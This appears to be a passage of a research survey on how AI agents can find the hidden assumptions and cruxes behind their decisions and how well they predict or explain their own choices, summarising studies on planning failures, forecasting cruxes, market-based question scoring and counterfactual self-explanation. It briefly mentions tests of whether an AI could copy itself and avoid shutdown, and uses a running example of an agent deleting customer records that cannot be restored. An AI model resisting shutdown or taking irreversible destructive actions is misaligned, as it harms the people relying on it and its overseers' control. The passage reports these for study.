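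Wang and colleagues tested PreFlect on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. With GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the basic agent solved 46.1% of them. Adding the review and re-planning alone raised this to 50.3%. Adding the past errors as well raised it to 58.2%, so the past errors account for about two-thirds of the gain. They helped most on the hardest tasks, raising the score from 23% to 38%, but that is only four more tasks out of 26.

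The model can use the past errors to learn which mistakes are common and the paired examples to learn what would have prevented them. Neither helps it much in deciding which plans deserve attention, since the reviewer found a serious problem in 74% of the plans it examined. The error types are also very general. For example, "Fails to check every condition" doesn't mention backups, though it might lead an agent to think of the backup.

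### Failures that give no sign

Some false assumptions cause no visible problem until it is too late. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) had six models write detailed plans for 100 recipes and ran the plans in a simulated kitchen. An immediate failure blocks a step, as when the agent tries to chop something without first picking up a knife. A latent failure lets the plan continue, as when the agent cuts raw chicken on a board and then uses the same unwashed board for salad. The salad failure is also irreversible, because no later step can make the salad safe.

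Lu and colleagues then tried a prompt they call counterfactual foresight. Before committing to each step, the model predicts how the step will change the kitchen, checks for unmet requirements and hazards, and revises the step if it finds any. The table gives the percentage of plans with each kind of failure before and after they introduced this prompt.

| Model | Immediate | Hidden | Irreversible |
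|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 → 38 | 56 → 17 | 24 → 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 → 35 | 29 → 20 | 28 → 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 → 75 | 32 → 24 | 20 → 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 → 62 | 48 → 35 | 36 → 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 → 99 | 52 → 43 | 45 → 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 → 99 | 46 → 37 | 34 → 37 |

For all six models, fewer plans had hidden failures, and the average number of irreversible failures per plan fell. But the share of plans with at least one irreversible failure rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 27B.

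Each half of the prompt mainly reduced a different kind of failure. When GPT-5.4 only tracked the state of the kitchen, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but its hidden failures stayed at about 1.1. When it only checked for hazards, its hidden failures halved to 0.55, but most of the immediate ones remained. A model can apparently track where the chopping board is accurately without considering whether the board is safe to use.

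Reviewing the finished plan once, with a checklist that included food safety, appliance safety and missing steps, worked about as well against hidden failures as step-by-step foresight. Hidden failures remained in 14% of GPT-5.4's plans and 16% of Claude's after the review, compared with 17% and 20% under step-by-step foresight. The checklist named the same kinds of failure that the benchmark measures, so the researchers had already done part of the listing. A developer writing a checklist for the records agent would have to know to include backups.

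When GPT-5.4 could see the result of each step before choosing the next, its immediate failures almost disappeared, but its hidden failures rose from 1.11 to as many as 1.98 per plan. The feedback from the simulated kitchen did not show when a board became contaminated. Similarly, when a database deletes records successfully, the result does not show that their backup is broken.

### Warnings and simulations during a task

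An agent can also get help from a second model that has learned where agents tend to fail. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a world model (a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action) to monitor an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The world model either stays silent or warns the agent about a coming failure so that the agent can change its next action.

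The training examples came from comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. Claude found the step where the failed run went wrong and wrote a warning for it, using only what the agent could have known at that point. The second model learned from these examples, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward based on whether the agent completed the task.

On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 54.6% to 71.4% after the first stage of training and to 78.9% after the second. On a set of website tasks, it rose from 72.7% to 75.0% and then 80.4%. Just showing the agent a successful run of a similar ScienceWorld task raised its success rate to 70.2%, so most of the first stage's gain on that benchmark may come from mere exposure to the environment.

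Warnings are hard to learn because most steps are safe. A model trained on the natural mix of safe and dangerous steps warned at only 3.2% of steps in ScienceWorld, and the agent succeeded 67.2% of the time. When trained on equal numbers of each, the model warned at 26.4% of steps, and the agent succeeded 72.3% of the time.

Both this model and PreFlect learn mainly from failed runs. This is a serious limitation for the records task, because a run that skips the backup check usually counts as a success, and more of these successful runs would not produce a warning about backups. To learn that warning, the system would need some tests in which the backup is broken and the scoring checks whether the records could be restored.

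An agent can also look for overlooked assumptions by trying an action in a simulation first. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families this option in games, navigation and robot tasks. The simulation was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks and the smallest Qwen model in 7%, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost all of them. On average, six of the nine models did worse with access to the simulation, and two did slightly better. Requiring models to use it lowered performance further.

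Qian and colleagues found that agents tend to simulate a single guess to confirm it. They suggest having an agent propose several possibilities and simulate each one. The study did not include Claude or Gemini models, and GPT-5 is now old, so current agents may use simulations better. Even so, the records agent would learn nothing about the backup from simulating a deletion unless it also simulated a restore.

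### Signs that a list is incomplete

One way to estimate how much is missing is to compare two lists that people or models made independently. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ items, and m items appear on both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one list has 12 assumptions, the other has 10, and 4 appear on both. The estimated total is 30. The two lists together contain 18 different assumptions, so about 12 are missing.

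This estimate assumes that the lists are independent and every assumption is equally easy to find. Two runs of the same model probably overlook the same things, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that a list is complete, although a small overlap is still good evidence that it is incomplete. Overlap also does not show whether the model has named the assumptions that matter.

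The content of a list can also reveal gaps. If every item concerns what the manager wants, the agent has probably not considered its tools, its permissions or the state of the data. If something goes wrong that no item would explain, the agent should revisit the list before continuing, since some gaps become apparent only during the work.

Ranking an incomplete list of assumptions can give the agent false confidence. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the backup works but never considers whether it has permission to restore it, which is independently 90% likely. It ranks the backup first, asks about it, and learns that it works. It now believes that deleting the records has an expected value of 10, but the 10% chance that it can't restore them makes the expected value −11.

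Asking about the backup improves the expected result from −12.89 to −10.85, averaged over both possible answers. This gain of 2.04 matches what the agent calculated from its list. But simply archiving the records would have been worth 4. The agent's ranking didn't show this because its list left out the assumption that made deletion a bad choice.

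## Predicting which questions will settle a decision

An agent that has listed its assumptions still has to pick out the ones its decision depends on before acting. The obvious method is to ask the model which questions would change its conclusion. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this on forecasts, where the conclusion is a single probability. One compared the questions a model named with the points on which its forecasts later differed. The other examined whether answers to the model's questions moved a prediction market.

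### Cruxes between people

The word "crux" comes from a technique for handling disagreements. Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, described it for CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a second claim B that meets three conditions:

- They disagree about B as well.
- The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false.
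- The person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true.

In CFAR's example, A is the claim that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Ideally B is easier to check than A. If it isn't, the two people look for a claim C that B depends on, and so on until they reach one they can research or test. Two engineers arguing about whether to delete customer records might find that they disagree about the backup, which they could then test.

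These conditions are too strict when a decision doesn't need every fact that supports it. If there are two independent copies of the customer records, for example, neither copy is a crux by itself. CFAR advises people who have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient" to say so and move on.

The technique also relies on people knowing what their own beliefs rest on. According to CFAR, each person has a "tremendous comparative advantage" at this, so both people should volunteer their own cruxes instead of guessing at each other's. CFAR gives no evidence for this claim in the text and admits that the search for cruxes is the method's weakest part.

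In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people to quantify their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and the 11 concerned participants were experts in the field. Over eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read, argued and proposed questions, most of which would be answered by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes, and what they would believe about catastrophe after a yes and after a no. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much the answer should be expected to change each person's belief.

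The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement. They mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were about research on making AI safe, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and evidence of AI systems seeking power.

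For at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a participant who puts the risk at 25% and considers a question that has a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. On average, the answer would remove about 0.04 of the participant's 0.81 bits of uncertainty, or 5%.

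All of these scores depend on people's predictions of how they would react to an answer. Nobody can compare the predictions with the real reactions until the answers arrive, and by then other events will have changed people's minds too. Researchers can check a language model's predictions much more easily, because they can run the model on the same question many times and see where its reasoning varies.

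### Three ways to find a model's cruxes

Reber and colleagues count a question as a crux if a model's forecasts of the same event disagree about its answer, and that answer could have changed their conclusions. They compared three ways of finding such questions:

1. They asked a model in advance what its forecasts would disagree about.
2. They gave a model one finished forecast and asked which facts it depended on.
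3. They gave a model two finished forecasts of the same event, asked which facts the two disagreed on, and repeated this for every pair.

They treated the third list as the standard and measured how well the first two matched it.

The forecasts came from two sources. The first was 59 games in March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. A model with web search wrote three scouting reports on each team, from different points of view. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, then forecast each game nine times, once for each pairing of one team's report with the other's. Before forecasting, the same model read all six reports and named cruxes, so it had all the evidence the forecasts would use.

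The second source was 15 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. Another small model, GPT-5-nano, forecast each event about 30 times, searching the web again each time. GPT-5.4, a larger and much more expensive model, named the cruxes in advance from the question text alone.

Comparing forecasts in pairs reveals disagreements even when both reach the same conclusion. One forecast might favor a team because it rarely loses the ball, while another might predict that the team will lose the ball often but win on rebounds. Nine forecasts make 36 pairs, and many of the pairs contain the same disagreements. After the researchers grouped questions with the same meaning, a typical basketball game had 4 distinct cruxes with two forecasts and 28 with nine, and the number showed no sign of levelling off. On Metaculus,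 the number levelled off at about 5.

The questions the models produced in advance were sensible, but they differed from the points on which the forecasts disagreed. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, GPT-5.4-nano's question was whether free throws would be decisive. Its forecasts disagreed about, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. For Frontier, GPT-5.4's question was whether the airline would keep enough cash to avoid filing for bankruptcy. Its forecasts disagreed about how to weigh the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines, and about a bankruptcy-risk score calculated from Frontier's accounts.

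### Why the overlap needs a baseline

To compare two lists of questions, the researchers had to decide when differently worded questions were equivalent. They drew 25 questions from each list, and a small model scored every pair on whether settling one question would necessarily settle the other. An algorithm then grouped the 50 questions by these scores. The overlap between the lists is the share of groups that contain questions from both.

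This number is hard to interpret by itself, because a question that matches nothing forms a group of one, which can never contain both lists. If most groups are that small, the overlap will be low however similar the lists are. Reber and colleagues therefore kept the groups fixed, shuffled the labels saying which list each question came from, and calculated the overlap again. They averaged the result over 1,000 shuffles. The chance that a group of c questions contains both labels after a shuffle is:

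P(shared) = 1 − 2 × C(25, c) / C(50, c)

Here C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The chance is 0% for a group of one, 51% for a group of two and 95% for a group of five. The Metaculus questions formed only about five groups per event, compared with about 20 per basketball game, so their baseline is much higher.

Reber and colleagues write that the models "do worse than a random shuffle". The shuffle baseline is the overlap to expect if the questions named in advance and the cruxes were random samples from the same collection of questions. It does not represent a model that guesses at random, since a list of unrelated questions would have zero overlap with the basketball cruxes, far below the baseline. An overlap well below the baseline means that the questions named in advance mostly match one another and not the ones that the forecasts disagreed about.

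### How well the models did

In basketball, the overlap between cruxes named in advance and cruxes found by comparison was 13.4%, compared with a shuffled baseline of 39.2%. The overlap was below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games. On Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with a baseline of 70.9%, and it was below the baseline for 13 of the 15 events. When GPT-5.4 named its Metaculus cruxes a second time, the gap between the baseline and the overlap changed by about ten points, so its size is uncertain, but it was well above zero both times.

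Reading a single finished forecast worked better. To make the test fair, the researchers removed every crux they had found by comparing that forecast with another, then scored both low-compute methods against the remaining cruxes.

| Source | Method | Overlap | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | Asked in advance | 14.6% | 41.4% |
| Basketball | Read from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
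| Metaculus | Asked in advance | 35.1% | 56.9% |
| Metaculus | Read from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The baselines for one forecast are lower because it gives fewer questions, about 12 per game and 6 per event. In basketball, those 12 or so questions matched 29% of the cruxes found by comparison, while the 25 questions named in advance matched only 26%. This suggests that having an agent draft its plan before listing what the plan depends on would be a cheap improvement. Extracting cruxes from one basketball forecast cost about a tenth of a cent. Comparing all 36 pairs cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents, not counting the forecasts themselves.

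Part of the gap arises because the model wrote vague questions, which form larger groups and so raise the baseline. Only 32% of the basketball cruxes named in advance gave a specific value, such as a turnover rate of 12%, compared with 91% of those found by comparison. When the researchers asked for specific values, 97% of the questions had one. The gap shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell, and the overlap stayed at about 17%.

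Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, also fell below their baselines in basketball, so the result was not limited to GPT models. When the researchers mixed GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3 in different roles, a model was only about one percentage point better at predicting the cruxes of its own forecasts than those of the other model. These two models showed almost none of the comparative advantage that CFAR attributes to people.

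### What a mismatch does and doesn't mean

Neither source tests a strong model that has the same evidence as the forecasts. In basketball, the models had the same evidence but were small or medium-sized. On Metaculus, GPT-5.4 was stronger, but only the forecasting model had web search, so GPT-5.4 could not have read about Frontier's accounts or the latest news on Spirit Airlines. An agent that has already looked through the customer database is better informed than GPT-5.4 was.

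The accuracy of the matching method is also uncertain. The researchers chose its instructions by testing them on 2,000 pairs of questions that another language model had labelled. That model labelled only 34 pairs as the same, and only 3 of those had one question from each list. The measured overlap depends on matches between the lists, and 3 examples are far too few to show how accurately the method recognises them.

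A more basic problem is that every crux counts equally. In 30 of the 59 games, all nine forecasts picked the same winner, so none of their disagreements changed the pick. Some disagreements may also come from the scouting reports, because one report can mention a fact that another leaves out. A model that ignored the number of turnovers in a single earlier game would lose marks, though it might have been right to ignore it. Reber and colleagues say that weighting each crux by the value of knowing its answer would address this, but they leave it to future work.

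The comparison method cannot find an assumption that every run shares, and it can easily miss one that nearly every run shares. If a model relies on the backup in 95% of its runs, the chance that it does so in all of nine runs is 0.95⁹, or 63%. With 30 runs the chance is still 21%, and it falls below 5% only at 59 runs. Adding runs from a different model might reveal the assumption sooner, provided that model relies on backups less often.

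The method is also harder to use on an agent, because a model can forecast a basketball game nine times without affecting it, but an agent can delete a set of customer records only once. Developers would have to run the agent on copies of the database or stop each run just before the deletion. Reber and colleagues studied only forecasts of yes-or-no events, and they leave open how to find the cruxes of a report, a plan or a change to a program.

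### Scoring a question by how far a market moves

Dai and colleagues avoid treating the model's own disagreements as the standard. Their benchmark, CruxBench, uses 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The price of a bet on "yes" serves as the public's probability for the event. For each market question, the test goes as follows:

1. The model gets up to ten news articles from before a chosen period, usually of 30 days, and has no web search.
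2. It writes one yes-or-no question that should have an answer within the period and should shed light on the market question.
3. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searches the news to find out what the answer was and when it became known.
4. The researchers take the average price over the 24 hours before that moment, p, and over the 24 hours after it, p′.

The score in bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability has moved from another:

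KL = p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

The Kullback–Leibler score is zero if the price does not move and positive if it moves in either direction. A simpler score, the fall in entropy, would give some useful news a negative score. For example, if a scandal cuts a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 50%, uncertainty rises, so the entropy score is −0.53 bits, while the Kullback–Leibler score is 0.74 bits. The two scores have the same average over a question's possible answers, and that average is the question's information gain. Dai and colleagues call it the value of information, but unlike Raiffa and Schlaifer's measure, it doesn't involve a choice between actions.

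A question that the second model can't settle scores zero, so a model gains nothing by being vague. The researchers checked a sample of answers and dates by hand and agreed with the second model on 92.6% of them.

To put the scores in context, Dai and colleagues calculated the average score at a randomly chosen hour in the period and the score at the best hour, which could be known only in hindsight.

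| Questions from | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| Random hour | 0.007 |
| Best hour in hindsight | 0.129 |

The differences are small. Prices moved by an average of 2.7 percentage points around the answers to Claude's questions and by 1.9 points around a random hour. Only the top three models beat the random hour by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers did not correct for testing eight models. The hindsight figure overstates the room for improvement, because some of the largest price moves came from events that no question could have anticipated.

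Across the eight models, the score correlated at 0.90 with a general index of AI capability from Epoch AI, a research group, which is a reason to expect newer models to do better. But the score rose by only 0.007 bits from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, despite the years of progress between them. The newest models are hard to test because the benchmark uses events from September 2025 onwards, and more recent training data might include their outcomes.

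Dai and colleagues also tested whether the questions helped other models forecast. They gave three models the news articles and asked them to forecast the market questions, with and without the answer to one of Claude's questions. The answer improved their average Brier score, the mean squared error of their probabilities, from 0.198 to 0.176. Questions from all eight models improved the score, though GPT-5.4's helped only modestly. Many of its high-scoring questions were about public announcements, which can move a price without being strong evidence of what will happen.

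### How the wording changes the score

In October 2025, thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, and Polymarket users bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect by mid-November. DeepSeek V3.1's question was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged by then. On 25 October, the authorities announced two arrests, and the market price rose from about 24% to about 43%. Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when the price already reflected the arrests, so DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

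DeepSeek's question was reasonable for somebody who had missed the news, since a yes would have told them about both the arrest and the charges. It scored badly because the market already reflected the arrest. The news and the answer to the question give some of the same information, so whichever comes second adds little. Similarly, asking the manager whether the backup works could be very useful at the start of a job but pointless after the agent has read the backup log.

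The scoring method makes a question's wording matter more than it would for an agent. The answer to 64% of the benchmark's questions was "no" simply because the event did not happen in time. News of this kind arrives gradually, as traders lose hope day by day, but the score includes only the change in the market around the deadline. A question about whether the jewels would be recovered by mid-November scored 0.0002 bits, although their return was exactly what people were betting on.

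A single score also depends partly on luck. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, scored 0.50 bits on whether the K-pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, while Claude scored 0.05. Llama's question happened to cover the announcement that moved the price, whereas Claude asked whether the group would appeal a court ruling. Dai and colleagues therefore treat only a model's average as meaningful. A developer who used the score as a training reward would need a great many questions to average out the luck.

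### Changing a belief and changing an action

A model could perfectly predict its own disagreements or the market's movements and still ask the wrong questions before acting, because neither test measures whether an answer changes what anyone should do.

In the records example, the agent should delete only if it is at least 97.1% confident in the backup. Suppose one piece of news raises its confidence from 50% to 70%. By the CruxBench formula, this is worth 0.119 bits, but the agent should archive the records both before and after. Another piece of news lowers its confidence from 98% to 96%. This is worth only 0.011 bits, less than a tenth as much, but now the agent should archive instead of deleting.

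The answer to a much larger question can also leave a decision unchanged. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. For that sceptic, even an answer that closed the gap between the two groups would not change what governments should do.

Developers could adapt the comparison method to decisions by comparing only runs that end in different actions. If an agent deletes the records in six runs and archives them in three, there are 18 ways to pair a deletion run with an archiving run, and each pair might show what separates the two groups. Disagreements about the report's format would mostly drop out, because they would be equally common in both groups. Any fact that remained would be associated with the choice but might not cause it. For example, the agent might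 mention the backup whenever it archives because it has already decided to be careful. To find out whether the backup makes the difference, developers would have to change what the agent is told about it and run the agent again.

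## Testing whether a model knows what its own decision depends on

Developers can find out whether a model's decision depends on something by changing that one thing and running the model again. Suppose an agent deletes old customer records and tells a developer that it would have archived them if the settings file had shown nightly backups as off. The developer can test this answer by switching backups off in a copy of the file and running the agent again to see whether it archives the records. If such answers were reliable, developers could ask the agent instead of rerunning it, which would be much less work.

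### The edit-and-rerun test

The full test has five steps:

1. Run the agent many times on the original task and record how often it makes each choice.
2. Ask the model which change to the task would have reversed its usual choice.
3. Make that change and no other.
4. Run the agent on the edited task the same number of times, each time in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains nothing from the earlier runs.
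5. Compare how often it makes each choice before and after the change.

Suppose the agent deletes the records in 26 of 30 runs when backups are on. If it deletes them in only 2 of 30 runs when backups are off, the model correctly named something its decision depends on. If it still deletes them in 25, the model's answer was wrong, even if it sounded sensible. The agent would also be deleting records that nobody could restore, which is a more serious problem.

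The fresh context is necessary because a model's first answer can bias its second if both are in the same conversation (Mayne, Kearns et al., *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, 2025).

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version of the test, in which one AI model investigates the odd behaviour of another. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 runs, answering that the function randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9 when the range is really 2 to 11. To test whether the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", were causing the mistake, the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b" and left the rest of the program alone. The mistake then occurred in 1 of 30 runs.

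Random variation can look like the effect of an edit. If an agent deletes the records half the time, the rates in two batches of 30 identical runs will typically differ by about 13 percentage points, and in two batches of 10 by about 22. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as having an effect only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as having no effect only if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. They left out edits that fell in between. Before the experiments began, they also fixed the yes-or-no question that defined the behaviour, so that the investigator could not redefine it to suit the results.

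An edit can also change more than the developer intended. Deleting the settings file would remove the line about backups along with everything else in it, and the agent might react to the missing file itself. Karvonen and colleagues had another model describe each edit without seeing its result and flag those that changed several things at once, which excluded about a tenth of the cases. In a separate check, an agent remade each edit from its description. The result did not recur in about another tenth of cases, which suggests that it had depended on the exact wording of the edit.

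### Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

A large enough change will reverse almost any decision, so a stricter test is whether a model knows where its decision would switch. Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on yes-or-no predictions based on two to four facts. In one task, the model used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the other two, it predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of facts (1,920 in the income task), so they knew exactly where its answers switched.

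They then asked the models to revise each description so that their prediction would be reversed. Without further instructions, the models nearly always succeeded. On the income data, 97% of their revisions reversed the prediction. But the revisions were much larger than necessary. When o3 had to revise the description of a cheaper house so that it would price the house above $1.5 million, it chose the most bedrooms, bathrooms, floors and floor space that the task allowed in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of revisions were the smallest that would work.

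When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually changed too little. Only 36% of their revisions on the income data reversed the prediction. The share of revisions that exactly matched the smallest working change rose to only 14.9% across all models and tasks.

The models therefore gave up some certainty to provide more information. A revision that goes far past the switching point will almost certainly change the decision, but it reveals little about where that point is. A small revision is much more informative if it changes the decision, and misleading if it doesn't. For example, an agent could truthfully say that it would archive the records if the company had never made a backup of any kind, but a developer could have guessed that. It would be more useful to know whether the agent would archive them if last night's backup had failed,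 which is closer to the kind of claim the models usually got wrong.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out unstable predictions as the cause of the failures. They tried 50 wordings of the income question on Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the revisions that had originally failed did so under all 50. The failures also weren't simply due to an inability to measure the size of a change, since o3 picked out the closest of four examples in all 1,000 trials but still failed to find most of the smallest working changes.

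The researchers favor the explanation that models do not try to predict their own answers. In the 30 samples of reasoning they read from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model aimed to make a small change but treated the predictor as some other system it could not consult. Prompting it to predict its own answers raised the share of minimal revisions that worked for house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that standard training rewards knowledge of the outside world but never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

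These seven models are now old, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) did find one in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, which used an easier test. They had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. The share of edits that succeeded rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. However, nobody can list every possible edit to a film review, so the study couldn't test whether the larger models were finding the smallest edit that would work.

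Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a better-looking explanation can be less accurate. When they told models to identify the reasons for a classification before editing the text, the edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence people had marked as relevant, but they reversed the model's own classification less often.

### Reporting how much each factor counts

A model may be unable to find its switching point and still know roughly how much each factor counts. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each character made one type of choice, between options that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character chose the option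 with the higher score:

score(o) = Σ wᵢ × oᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight on attribute i, and oᵢ is the option's value for that attribute on a common scale. The models trained on 50 choices by each character and were never given the weights. Common sense could not reveal the weights either, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers had the trained models make a new set of choices and used these to estimate how heavily the models weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would mean that the reports were perfectly in proportion. For the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, the correlations were only .10 and −.01.

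After a second round of training on accurate reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to .74 and .75. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

The researchers tested whether this training generalized by introducing 100 new characters who made new types of choice. The models had no trained preferences for these characters, so they had to rely on their own ideas of what each would want. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini. A model could guess some of these weights from what people generally like, so this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for random weights. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open how the models produce accurate reports. Learning to choose by certain weights might create a tendency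 to report those weights without the model examining its own workings.

### Why a good report can give the wrong switching point

Both findings can be true because a small error in a reported weight can cause a large error in the switching point. Suppose a model choosing between two condos gives natural light a weight of 60 and quiet a weight of 40. The first condo is better on light by 0.5 and worse on quiet by 0.6, so it wins by 60 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.6 = 6 points. The model would switch to the second condo if the first one's advantage in light fell by more than 6/60, or 0.1.

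Now suppose the model reports its weights as 55 and 40, which is nearly right. By those weights, the first condo scores only 3.5 points higher, and the choice should switch once its advantage in light falls by 3.5/55, or about 0.064. A developer who tested this by reducing the advantage by 0.07 would find that the model still chose the first condo. An 8% error in the weight for light causes a 36% error in the switching point, and the error in the switching point would be even larger if the two condos were more evenly matched.

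The scoring also differs, because reports that are roughly in proportion earn credit under a correlation, while a revision that stops just short of the switching point fails. An agent could therefore be right that it cares much more about the backup than about the report's format, but wrong about whether it would still delete the records if it were only 95% confident in the backup.

### Predicting a model's choices from its explanations

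Developers may not need the exact switching point if an explanation helps them predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A second model saw a question, the first model's answer, and a similar question in which at most two facts were different. It predicted the first model's answer to the similar question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removed:

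gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models. No explanation could remove every error, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly to calculate the highest gain a perfect predictor could achieve. This maximum was 78% for Qwen3 32B, whose actual gain was 36%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, whose actual gain was 35%. Randomness therefore explained less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

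Some explanations made prediction worse. For 5% to 15% of the questions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.

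### Training models to predict the effect of a change

If models predict their own behaviour badly because training never rewards accurate predictions, developers could start rewarding them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: B" at the end, and recorded how its answers changed without the hint. They then trained it to predict whether its answer would change and what the new answer would be. Before training, it got both right in 8.9% of cases and rarely predicted that the hint had made a difference. After training, it got both right in 83.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, trained the same way to predict Qwen's answers, got both right in only 58.1%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can use information about itself that other models lack.

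Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so its explanations may describe its earlier behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in models trained on records of their earlier behaviour. When the training penalised changes to that behaviour, the models still changed slightly, but their explanations mostly matched the new behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the models explained their old behaviour better than their current behaviour. A developer who combines this training with other training should therefore repeat the edit-and-rerun test on the finished model.

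Karvonen and colleagues trained models on edits to ordinary conversations, where the causes of behaviour are much more varied than a single obvious hint in a known place. The models became much better at predicting how an edit would affect them, even in a type of conversation that was missing from the training data. But they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted their behaviour just by reading the conversation. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own.

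The evidence on whether models have special knowledge of themselves is mixed. Li and colleagues found a large advantage on one narrow task. In the study of 18 models, a model's own explanations beat those of other models by 2 to 4 percentage points of gain. Reber and colleagues found an advantage of only about one point in predicting cruxes. A developer who wants to know why an agent deleted the records may learn as much by showing the transcript to a different, stronger model as by asking the agent.

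### Training models to admit what influenced them

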